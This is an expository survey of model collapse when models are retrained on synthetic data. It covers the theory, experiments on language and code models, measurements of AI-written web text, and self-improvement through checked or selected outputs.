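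The number of synthetic samples, $M$, does not appear in the formula. One outside example among $M$ synthetic ones pulls the parameters towards the truth by an amount proportional to $1/M$. The variance that sampling noise adds each round is also proportional to $1/M$, so the balance between the two does not depend on $M$. One outside example among a million synthetic ones keeps the model as close to the truth as one among a thousand, but reaching that balance takes about a thousand times as many rounds. In simulations lasting ten million rounds, an Ising model of ten magnets, trained each round on 50 of its own samples and one outside example, did not collapse, and its parameter followed the predicted distribution.

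How close is that to the truth? The Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of patients who arrive in an hour, gives an exact answer. Suppose the true mean is $\vartheta_0$ and training uses no prior. The model's estimate then follows a gamma distribution with mean $\vartheta_0$ and variance $\vartheta_0/2m$. As a fraction of the true mean, its standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2m\vartheta_0}}.$$

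With a true mean of 5 and one outside count per round, this is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx 32\%$. The estimate continues to vary by about 1.6 in either direction, and it is below 3 or above 7 in roughly one round in five. Reducing the variation to 5% requires $2m\vartheta_0 = 400$, or 40 outside counts per round.

Averaging $k$ real counts gives an estimate with variance $\vartheta_0/k$. The loop is therefore only as accurate as an average of $2m$ real counts, however long it runs. A loop could take in 10,000 real counts, one per round, and still produce an estimate only about as good as the average of two, because it discards each count after one round and what the model learned from it soon fades. The factor of 2 also fits the simulations by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which synthetic data sampled without adjustment made the fresh real data more useful.

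Rare events are more easily lost. If the true mean is 0.1 and one outside count arrives per round, the estimate is below about 0.01 half the time. In the clinic example, with one real record per round, a tuberculosis case would appear in the real records only once every 100 rounds on average. The model could produce no tuberculosis cases for long periods, though not permanently.

King's College London's press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) simplified this result, saying that as little as one data point from the outside world prevented collapse "in all cases". It omits that an outside point has to be added in every round. After a one-off addition, the loop is closed again and the model collapses as before. The paper also does not cover all cases. Jangjoo and colleagues write that one point "may" be enough, depending on the model and the source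 of the data. If the outside clinic reported only colds, for example, its records would not keep influenza in the model. The press release mentions similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but tests on larger networks were still to come.

A prior can prevent collapse without any outside data, but it provides no information about the world. With $m=0$ the stationary distribution is $c\,p_0(\theta)^2$, which does not depend on the data that the first model learned from. The model's outputs stay varied but eventually reflect only what its designers assumed. Some priors do not prevent collapse on their own. For Poisson counts, Jangjoo and colleagues tried the exponential prior $\lambda e^{-\lambda\vartheta}$, which favours small means, and once one round's samples were all zero, every later estimate was zero too.

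Adding one outside count per round to the same prior prevented collapse but left a permanent bias. The average estimate is then $m\vartheta_0/(m+\lambda)$, so with $m=1$, $\lambda=1$ and a true mean of 5, the model's estimate averages 2.5. Synthetic data add no new evidence against the prior, so even a million synthetic points don't overwhelm it as a million real observations would.

### Real and synthetic data without labels

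A developer who accumulates data can do better than this, because every real example stays in the pool. But nobody can reliably tell which examples on the web are real. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes what happens when a model treats real and generated examples alike. In the paper's setup, the model fits a bell curve, in any number of dimensions, to a pool that starts with real samples. In round $t$, $n_t$ new samples join the pool. Each comes from the current model with probability $\alpha_t$ and from the real distribution otherwise. The next model then fits all $N_{t+1}$ samples now in the pool.

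They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

The first factor is the real share of the batch, and the second is the batch's weight in the pool, so each term measures how much new real information a round adds. With batches of equal size, the weight shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Since $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, any constant share of real data is eventually enough, even one sample in a thousand.

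The share of real data can even shrink towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough. With a share of $1/\ln(t+2)$ in round $t$, which is 22% in the hundredth round and 11% in the ten-thousandth, the model still converges to the truth. With a share of $1/\sqrt t$, which is 10% and 1% in the same rounds, it does not. The number of real samples in the pool grows without limit, but the synthetic ones outnumber them too heavily for the model to benefit. If no new real data come in, the squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its starting value.

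Convergence in the end can still be uselessly slow. For a constant synthetic share $\alpha$ and a constant batch size, Turgeman and Tirer found that the expected squared error of the mean shrinks in proportion to

$$\begin{cases}N^{-1} & \text{if }\alpha<\tfrac12,\\[2pt] N^{-1}\ln N & \text{if }\alpha=\tfrac12,\\[2pt] N^{-2(1-\alpha)} & \text{if }\alpha>\tfrac12,\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool. The first line is the ordinary rate for real data, apart from a constant factor.

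The change at one half comes from the different rates at which two kinds of error shrink. One is sampling noise, whose square shrinks as $1/N$. The other is error inherited from earlier rounds. Suppose the current mean is 1 cm too high. The synthetic part of the next batch will also be 1 cm too high on average, and only the real part will correct it. Increasing the pool by 1% therefore removes only $(1-\alpha)\%$ of the inherited error, so the error shrinks as $N^{-(1-\alpha)}$ and its square as $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. When more than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared inherited error shrinks more slowly than the squared sampling noise, so inherited error dominates.

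When each batch is 90% synthetic, the squared error shrinks as $N^{-0.2}$, where $N$ is the size of the pool. Halving the squared error therefore requires a pool $2^{1/0.2}=2^5=32$ times as large, whereas with only real data, doubling the pool would be enough. Halving the typical error requires a pool 1,024 times as large. At 99% synthetic, even halving the squared error requires a pool about $10^{15}$ times as large. The error can also rise before it falls. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added 10 per round, the error first rose by 25% when the synthetic share was 90%.

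Being able to recognise the real samples would then be extremely valuable. In the same simulations, a pool of a million samples that was 90% synthetic gave an estimate only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. The pool contained about 100,000 real samples, so discarding the synthetic ones would have increased the equivalent number of real samples about a thousandfold. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the benefit of perfect detection never exceeds a constant factor, however large the pool becomes.

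Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They first trained it on 5,000 real images, which gave an FID of 33.8, and then added 5,000 more images in each of eight further rounds. The last column of the table shows the FID of a model trained only on the real images in the final pool.

| Synthetic share of each batch | Final FID | FID with synthetic images removed |
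|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Both the order and the much greater benefit of removing synthetic images at 75% than at 25% match the theory. However, the model with 75% synthetic data stopped improving after a few rounds, whereas the theory predicts continued slow improvement. The researchers suggest that their simple training procedure may be responsible. The comparison is also imperfect because they ran each setting only once and, from the fourth round on, trained each 75% model by continuing from the previous one instead of starting afresh.

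Outside data can also reach a model through other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* treats models as a network in which some learn from others' output. In its results, the network's structure alone determines which models collapse. One model in its example trains only on synthetic data but does not collapse, because the model that supplies the data learns only from stable sources. A developer therefore needs to know where the generator of a synthetic example got its own information, not only whether a machine wrote the example.

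### Why 0.1% synthetic data can count as collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025). According to Ott's summary, they proved that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. The harm tends to increase with model size, up to the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a similar conclusion, that simple adjustments to the mixture cannot generally prevent collapse unless they eventually remove "all but a vanishing proportion of synthetic data". By contrast, Turgeman and Tirer proved that a vanishing proportion of real data can be enough to prevent collapse.

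Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what is wrong with the synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the generator has no flaw of its own. It samples exactly from a curve fitted to the pool, so its samples get better whenever the pool does. Now suppose instead that the generator always adds the same error $b$, and that a share $\alpha$ of each new batch comes from it. If the pool's average is off by $\delta$, the next batch is off by $\alpha(\delta+b)$. The pool stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

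$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,b.$$

More data of the same kind cannot reduce this error. Suppose a model learns people's average height, and its samples always average 1 cm taller than its training data. If half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate settles 1 cm too high. At 90% it settles 9 cm too high, because each round adds to the error left by the last. At 0.1% it settles only 0.001 cm too high. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, sampling noise is larger than that error until the pool contains about 49 million heights. Beyond that point the synthetic data halt improvement, as in the pessimistic result, but the estimate is already accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre.

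How much such a floor matters depends on the task. It would be harmless when estimating average height, but a developer who pays for a thousand times more data expects a better model and might not get one. Generators in real use do have consistent flaws. One is the preference for likely outputs at low sampling temperatures, and Marchi and colleagues proved that a little outside data in every round does not correct it.

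Whether collapse occurs also depends on the model's statistical properties. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood when synthetic data are added to the original dataset and no new real data follow. Under assumptions similar to those long used to prove that maximum likelihood works, they showed that models can avoid collapse even as the real fraction shrinks towards zero. Turgeman and Tirer point out that, with a fixed number of samples per round, this guarantee covers only a finite number of rounds. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases outside these assumptions in which a model that would learn the truth from enough real data collapses arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data stay in the training set. Nobody has shown that large neural networks meet the assumptions.

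The rest of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, call it collapse only if the error grows without limit. Alemohammad and colleagues require only that the distance from the real distribution grows. According to Kazdan and colleagues, earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues looks at whether the error falls more slowly with additional data than it would if all the data were real. The same regime can therefore count as collapse under one definition but not under another.

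| Regime | Error grows without limit | Error rises above the first model's | Error falls more slowly than with real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything (regression) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulate, no fresh real data (regression) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulate, batches 90% synthetic (bell curve) | No | Only at first | Yes |
| Accumulate, batches 0.1% synthetic with a constant error (heights) | No | No | Yes, once the pool is very large |

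*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes collapse as "mitigated" rather than prevented when a loop's error levels off above the first model's. By that standard, accumulation alone only mitigates collapse in the regression example, where the error settles 64% above its starting value. Schaeffer and colleagues, who care most about whether future models will become useless, find the same kind of plateau reassuring. They add that in some cases the plateau depends on synthetic data accumulating no faster than at a steady rate.

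## What happens to language models, in experiments and on the web

The theory of collapse deals mostly with bell curves, regressions and simple counting. For language models the evidence comes from experiments, which usually measure perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts a real text of $L$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

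Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model does about as well as a random guess among 34 candidates.

### Small models retrained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2024. They used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, very small even at the time. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then took each 64-token block of the training articles and wrote the next 64 tokens. They trained the next model on this synthetic text and continued this way for nine rounds. They ran the whole experiment five times.

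When the researchers kept none of the original articles, perplexity seems to have risen by 20 to 28 points, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. Even after that rise, it was still well below 115, so the later models retained some of what the first had learned. When each round's training data also included a random 10% of the original articles, the researchers describe the damage as minor. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the difference may not be due only to the original articles.

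Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant text about architecture, while the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the rounds, the models wrote more text that the first model rated as highly probable, as expected if the tail of the distribution was disappearing. They also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced, so their output narrowed and gained new errors at the same time. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

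The loop was not fully closed, because the prompts in every round came from real articles. But the test was unusually harsh in another respect, because the models generated text by beam search, which keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step (five in this case) and so favours likely text, much as a low temperature does. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of sampling noise from the effect of this preference for likely text.

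Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model's statements are true. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with factual questions. They retrained Gemma 3 1B, a Google chat model with a billion parameters, for about 15 rounds on short pieces of Wikipedia text, with a synthetic share of 25%, 50% or 100%. After each round, the model answered 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

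They divide the decline into three stages. In stage A, "knowledge preservation", the model answers reliably and in the requested form. In stage B, "knowledge collapse", accuracy falls but the answers remain fluent, well formed and confident. In stage C, "instruction-following collapse", the text becomes incoherent and accuracy drops to about 25%, the same as guessing. With purely synthetic data, the model entered stage B early and went on to stage C. With half synthetic data, it reached stage B about midway through the experiment, and with a quarter, it reached stage B only in the later rounds.

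One question was about what motivated the Spanish in America, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés. The original model gave the right answer, expanding the territories under Spanish control, with a probability of 0.999. After six rounds of training with a quarter synthetic data, the model answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936, and added that the text explicitly stated this. The answer was wrong and poorly calibrated, and its form would not have warned a user.

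How soon a model failed depended on the prompt format. On US history questions, when half the training data was synthetic, prompts with worked examples stopped working by round six, while prompts for a short answer worked until about round eight. Training only on text related to world religions slowed the loss of accuracy on that subject from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points per round. However, the researchers had picked this text for its similarity to the test questions, so the method may not protect knowledge that nobody has thought to test.

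The decline was faster when more of the training text was synthetic, which supports the view that the model's own text caused it. But no run used real text alone, and repeatedly training a chat model on raw Wikipedia text could by itself make it worse at answering exam questions. The paper is also inconsistent. It gives an average accuracy of 72% for short-answer prompts, but its graph of the same experiment stays below 40%. The original model should be identical in all three conditions, yet in the table of sample answers it gives a different answer in one of them. The order of the stages is plausible, but the exact round given for each deserves little weight.

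### Programs that stop working

Code can be checked more objectively, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and its successor trained on 5,000 of those programs.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the 5,000. They accepted every program, accepted only those that passed an automatic outside check, or had the model score its own programs and kept the top quarter. The outside check was either Python's compiler or a pair of simple rules about length and repetition. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved problems from HumanEval+, a standard set of programming exercises. Where the researchers tried two checks of the same kind, the table gives the better result.

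| Model (parameters) | Before | After 5 rounds, no review | After 5 rounds, outside check | After 5 rounds, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got worse under every policy. Qwen2.5-Coder went from the best of the four to the worst when nobody reviewed its output. Results were just as bad on a second set of exercises, MBPP+, where StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review.

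Song and colleagues argue that self-review is bound to fail if the reviewer deteriorates along with the writer. Let $p(c\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and $r(x,c)$ the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

$$q(c\mid x)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid x)\,r(x,c')}.$$

If the reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, $r$ cancels, so $q=p$ and the review has no effect on the training data. One kind of self-review moved in this direction in the experiments, as the scores rose over the rounds while fewer of the programs were correct.

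The paper concludes that stable retraining needs outside verification. Its results support this only weakly, since self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The outside checks were also very lenient, as none tested whether a program did what the prompt asked. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compiler check raised the share of accepted programs that were runnable from 33% to 90%, but a runnable program can still sort a list in the wrong order.

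### Synthetic text in a single round of pretraining

These three experiments repeatedly fine-tuned finished models on small datasets. A developer who builds a new model usually pretrains it from scratch on a very large dataset, perhaps only once per generation. To study this situation, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, pretrained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, on 50 billion tokens. The human text came from Dolma, a large curated collection, and the synthetic text from Cosmopedia, which the language model Mixtral had written. The researchers measured perplexity on 22 kinds of text, including the five below.

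| Test text | All human training data | Mostly synthetic, some human | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 15.5 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| Wikipedia | 24.3 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 23.5 | 30.3 | 67.0 |
| Posts on the forum Hacker News | 32.5 | 40.4 | 88.0 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 30.7 | 56.3 | 129.8 |

A single round harmed the model, raising perplexity by about half on biomedical papers and more than quadrupling it on the parliamentary proceedings, probably because the proceedings are in many languages and the synthetic text is in English. For most kinds of text, perplexity rose by far the most when the last human data was removed, so a minority of human text preserved much of the model's coverage.

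Zhu and colleagues then used a larger model, Llama-3-8B, to measure how predictable the training documents were. Human documents had perplexities from 1 to over 100, but nearly all the synthetic ones were below 14. They tried to correct this narrower range by selecting the synthetic documents that most resembled human ones, but models trained on the selection did about as well as before. Selection only changes the proportions of what a generator has written, so it cannot add kinds of document that the generator never writes.

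The largest model in any of these experiments has 7 billion parameters, and the repeated loops omit most of what a commercial developer would do. A developer would normally keep the old data, add new material from many sources, and refuse to release a model worse than its predecessor. The experiments therefore cannot show whether commercial models would decline, or how fast. They do show that real language models can degrade badly within five to fifteen rounds. Sampling noise alone would not degrade them that quickly, so biased sampling and imperfect training must cause much of the decline.

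### How closed the real loop is

A developer who trains on new web pages gets whatever mixture of human and AI writing the web contains. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center measured this mixture in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They ran an AI detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026.

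In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing, but many of the others were published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%. The 10% figure matters to a developer who trains on the whole archive, and the 35% figure to one who adds only recent pages to an older collection.

In samples from 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The figure for government pages is based on about five flagged pages out of 669, and the detector had already flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of such pages before ChatGPT existed. AI text is clearly rarer on these sites, but the sample is too small to estimate how rare it is.

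The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure. Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these pages are not a random subset of the web. Both figures probably underrepresent pages behind paywalls and logins. The detector also wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. It agreed with a second detector in 96% of cases, but about 90% agreement would have occurred by chance because most pages are human-written by either measure, and the same company, Pangram, makes both detectors. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of about one page in four by August 2026 is much higher than Pew's 10%, so even the overall share is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

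In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They drew monthly samples of only new sites from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025. To avoid counting popular sites too heavily, they balanced the samples by date of first archiving, file type, top-level domain and depth within a site. They then ran a Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each page's earliest archived version. Pew's matching figure offers limited support, because Pew also used a Pangram detector and the two figures cover different periods.

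The researchers also tested whether the web had changed in ways people fear. They found that sites varied less in meaning in months with more AI text. On average, AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and their tone was about twice as positive. The researchers found no significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that distinct writing styles were disappearing.

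The accuracy result is weak evidence that accuracy has held up. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check claims from five articles each, which covers at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight per month. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must be at least about 0.34 in size to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline. The positive findings have a different weakness, because the share of AI text rose steadily over the period and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily. The direct comparison between AI-written and other sites is more convincing.

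For the question of collapse, the detectors' main limitation is that they identify style, not information. If a nurse gives a chatbot her notes on a local outbreak and asks for a readable article, a detector may flag the result even though it contains facts that were not in any model's training data. An article that a chatbot writes from a one-line prompt may add almost nothing new, yet both count equally towards the 35%. The share of new web text that models wrote with little or no new information could therefore be considerably smaller, and none of these studies measured it.

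### Models that learn from one another

Web text also comes from many different models, so a new model will learn from its competitors' output as well as its predecessor's. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) tested this with pairs and trios of small models. In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.2 1B trained on a shared collection of books. Each also had private training data, which was science questions for one and school mathematics problems for the other. In each of 15 rounds, both models wrote new text, and their successors trained on a mixture of the original data and the pooled output.

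The table shows how well they predicted the correct answers before and after, measured by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is again better.

| Share of model-written training text | Science model on mathematics | Mathematics model on science | Mathematics model on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Half | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| All | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 |

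When half the training data was synthetic, each model became much better at the other's subject and lost almost nothing in its own. The science model never saw the real mathematics problems, but it learned some of what they contained from the mathematics model's output, so this text was grounding input for it even though a machine had written it. When all the training data was synthetic, the mathematics model lost much of its own skill.

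The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues compared the meaning of their answers on a scale where 1 means identical. On science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was synthetic, but fell slightly, to 0.70, when none was. On mathematics prompts, it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with half synthetic data and fell to 0.79 with none. This convergence limits the benefit of exchanging outputs, because each model can gain only information that the other has and it lacks. Once they have exchanged that information, further rounds add little. Similar models are also more likely to make the same errors, so comparing their answers would expose fewer mistakes.

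A model can collapse even when one of its sources is stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* gives an example of a model that learns from two others, one stable and one that trains only on its own output. According to the paper's theory, the learner collapses as well, meaning that its error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. This happens because the self-trained model keeps producing errors, and the learner gives equal weight to both models' output.

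### Why leading models have kept improving

Frontier models have kept improving despite this, partly because developers rarely throw data away. Vu and colleagues collected what the makers of the GPT, Llama and Phi models had disclosed about their training data, and found that new generations reuse older collections and add to them. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, reused the code and synthetic textbooks from Phi-1.5 and added filtered web text. Filtering helps because it removes poor text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Since 2023 most developers have published little about their data, so outsiders can only infer that they still reuse old data.

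Another reason is that developers don't use synthetic text indiscriminately. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text with two kinds of synthetic text generated by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For the first kind, Mistral rephrased real web pages as clear encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote new textbook chapters using only keywords from the web.

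At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text by itself had no such advantage, and its best share of the data settled at about 30%. Textbooks by themselves gave clearly worse results than web text. A model trained with textbooks as a third of its data overtook one trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained with two thirds textbooks stayed behind. Rephrased text from a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and in encyclopaedic style it was consistently worse.

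These results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that synthetic text was generally harmful. The kind of synthetic text probably explains much of the difference. A rephrased page keeps the facts from the human-written original, so it adds outside information to the training data, whereas a textbook chapter written from keywords contains mostly information already in the model that generated it. The choice of human text also matters. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, which are easy to improve on, while Zhu and colleagues used a curated collection.

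Zhu and colleagues' own remedy stays even closer to human writing. It keeps the human document and redraws only the tokens that a language model gives a probability of at least 99%. A redrawn token will almost always be the same as before, so the text should hardly change. In further training on biomedical text, the edited version raised the average test score of OLMo-1B from 38.8 to 40.9, and that of Llama-3-8B from 56.0 to 56.5. These gains are small, but the edits did no evident damage overall, whereas replacing whole documents did.

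Kang and colleagues studied a single round and measured only loss, so their results don't show whether the models knew fewer rare facts. Higher scores on general tests don't show this either. Suppose rare questions make up 5% of a test. If a new model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on common questions but falls from 30% to 20% on rare ones, the overall score still rises from 77.5% to 86.5%. Better algorithms and more computing power can also hide a loss completely, because a new model might know more rare facts than its predecessor but fewer than it would have learned from better data.

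Microsoft's Phi-4, whose training relied heavily on textbook-style synthetic data, may be a practical example of such a trade-off. According to Kang and colleagues, its developers credit this data with improving the model's reasoning but acknowledge that it can also limit factual grounding and increase the risk of hallucination.

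## Learning from self-made data that has been checked or selected

A model can improve by training on its own output if something outside the model picks out the good examples. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of integration in calculus. Finding the integral of a complicated formula can be very hard, but a computer can quickly test a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few points. Suppose a model finds the right integral in one of 50 attempts. The test identifies the right answer, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce it next time.

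### Generate, check, keep, retrain

In the basic loop, the model generates several answers to each problem, a checker tests them, and the model trains on those that pass. The retrained model then generates new answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early example, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a language model writes out its reasoning and trains on solutions that reach the known answer. Many newer systems use reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they earn a reward, such as one point for passing the check, and less likely if they don't.

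For code, the checker can run each program on test inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A paper by He and colleagues describes Absolute Zero, a system that needs no human-written problems or solutions. The model invents the problems, the reference answers come from running code, and the reward depends only on tests.

In mathematics, the checker can be a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Lean can check in seconds a proof that might take a mathematician years to find. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language.

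In games, the rules determine whether a solution is correct or which player wins. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a few sums are enough to check a solution. In a game such as chess, a model can play against itself while a program enforces the rules and reports the winner. The result gives the model information from outside itself, even though it chose every move.

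All these checks can miss errors. A program can pass its tests and fail on other inputs, and Lean can confirm a proof of a mistranslated statement. A checker that tests only the final answer will also accept bad reasoning that leads to a correct one.

### How good the checker has to be

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. An outside checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. When the model judges its own answers, it also accepts 90% of the correct ones, but it accepts 80% of the wrong ones.

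| | Outside checker | Model judging itself |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 93% | 63% |

If $p$ is the generator's error rate, and the checker accepts a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

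$$\frac{(1-p)\,\phi}{(1-p)\,\phi+p\,\psi}.$$

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a verdict reveals about whether an answer is correct. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely. In this example, the outside checker provides about 0.51 bits per answer, and the model's own judgement provides about 0.014.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many errors a checker can compensate for when the task is to sort examples into two classes. They define a breakdown point,

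$$p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

which is the error rate at which exactly half of the accepted labels are correct. They proved that, with unlimited synthetic data, a model trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this point, and always wrong if it is above. The breakdown point is 90% for the outside checker in the example and 53% for the model judging itself.

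A checker that accepts everything has a breakdown point of 50%. The theorem therefore implies that a generator that is wrong 40% of the time could train a perfect successor without any checking, which is too optimistic for most real models. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the theory treats the generator's errors as noise in the labels. A real generator tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and its successor learns that mistake.

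Feng and colleagues' own experiments show the value of checking in a more realistic setting, where a model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%.

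The researchers then trained new models on the generator's answers, using one answer per matrix. Without checking, even 10 million answers produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model still beat the generator when the checker kept every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, even though only about a third of the kept answers were correct. An answer that misses the 1% tolerance may still be close, which probably explains why so many wrong answers did little harm.

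A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, used it to summarise all the articles, and then trained models on different selections of its summaries. Training on the eighth that overlapped most with the human summaries produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. Llama-3 writes better summaries than the fine-tuned Llama-2, but training on the summaries it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on the summaries most predictable to Llama-2 itself produced a better model than the one that wrote them.

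The apparent self-improvement in that last result involved outside information. Feng and colleagues point out that most of the articles were new to the generator, so the selected pairs of articles and summaries contained information that its original training data lacked. In the eigenvalue task, where the model only chose among its own answers for a given matrix, self-selection brought no gain.

When the loop runs for many rounds, the checker's mistakes matter more. Suppose each new model reproduces the answers it trained on in the same proportions. If the checker's mistakes were random each time, a second round of checking would raise the share of correct answers from 93% to 99%. If the checker always judges a given answer the same way, every answer that passed the first round passes again, and the share stays at 93%.

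Yi and colleagues proved a stronger result for linear regression. Checked data can improve a model at first, mainly by reducing random error, but repeated retraining eventually moves the model to what they call the checker's "knowledge center". Suppose people's average height is 170 cm and the checker favours samples consistent with an average of 171 cm. A model that starts with an estimate of 175 cm will improve until it reaches 171 cm, while one that starts at 170.2 cm will get worse as it moves towards 171 cm. A stricter checker changes only how quickly this happens.

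The early gains can still be large. Yi and colleagues first trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of retraining on checked samples, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a checker, the images degraded severely.

### Rewarding agreement

For many questions, no program can check the answer. One substitute is a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that voting helps if the answers are independent and each is right more than half the time. With 25 answers, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 15% of the time if each has a 40% chance and the wrong answers all agree.

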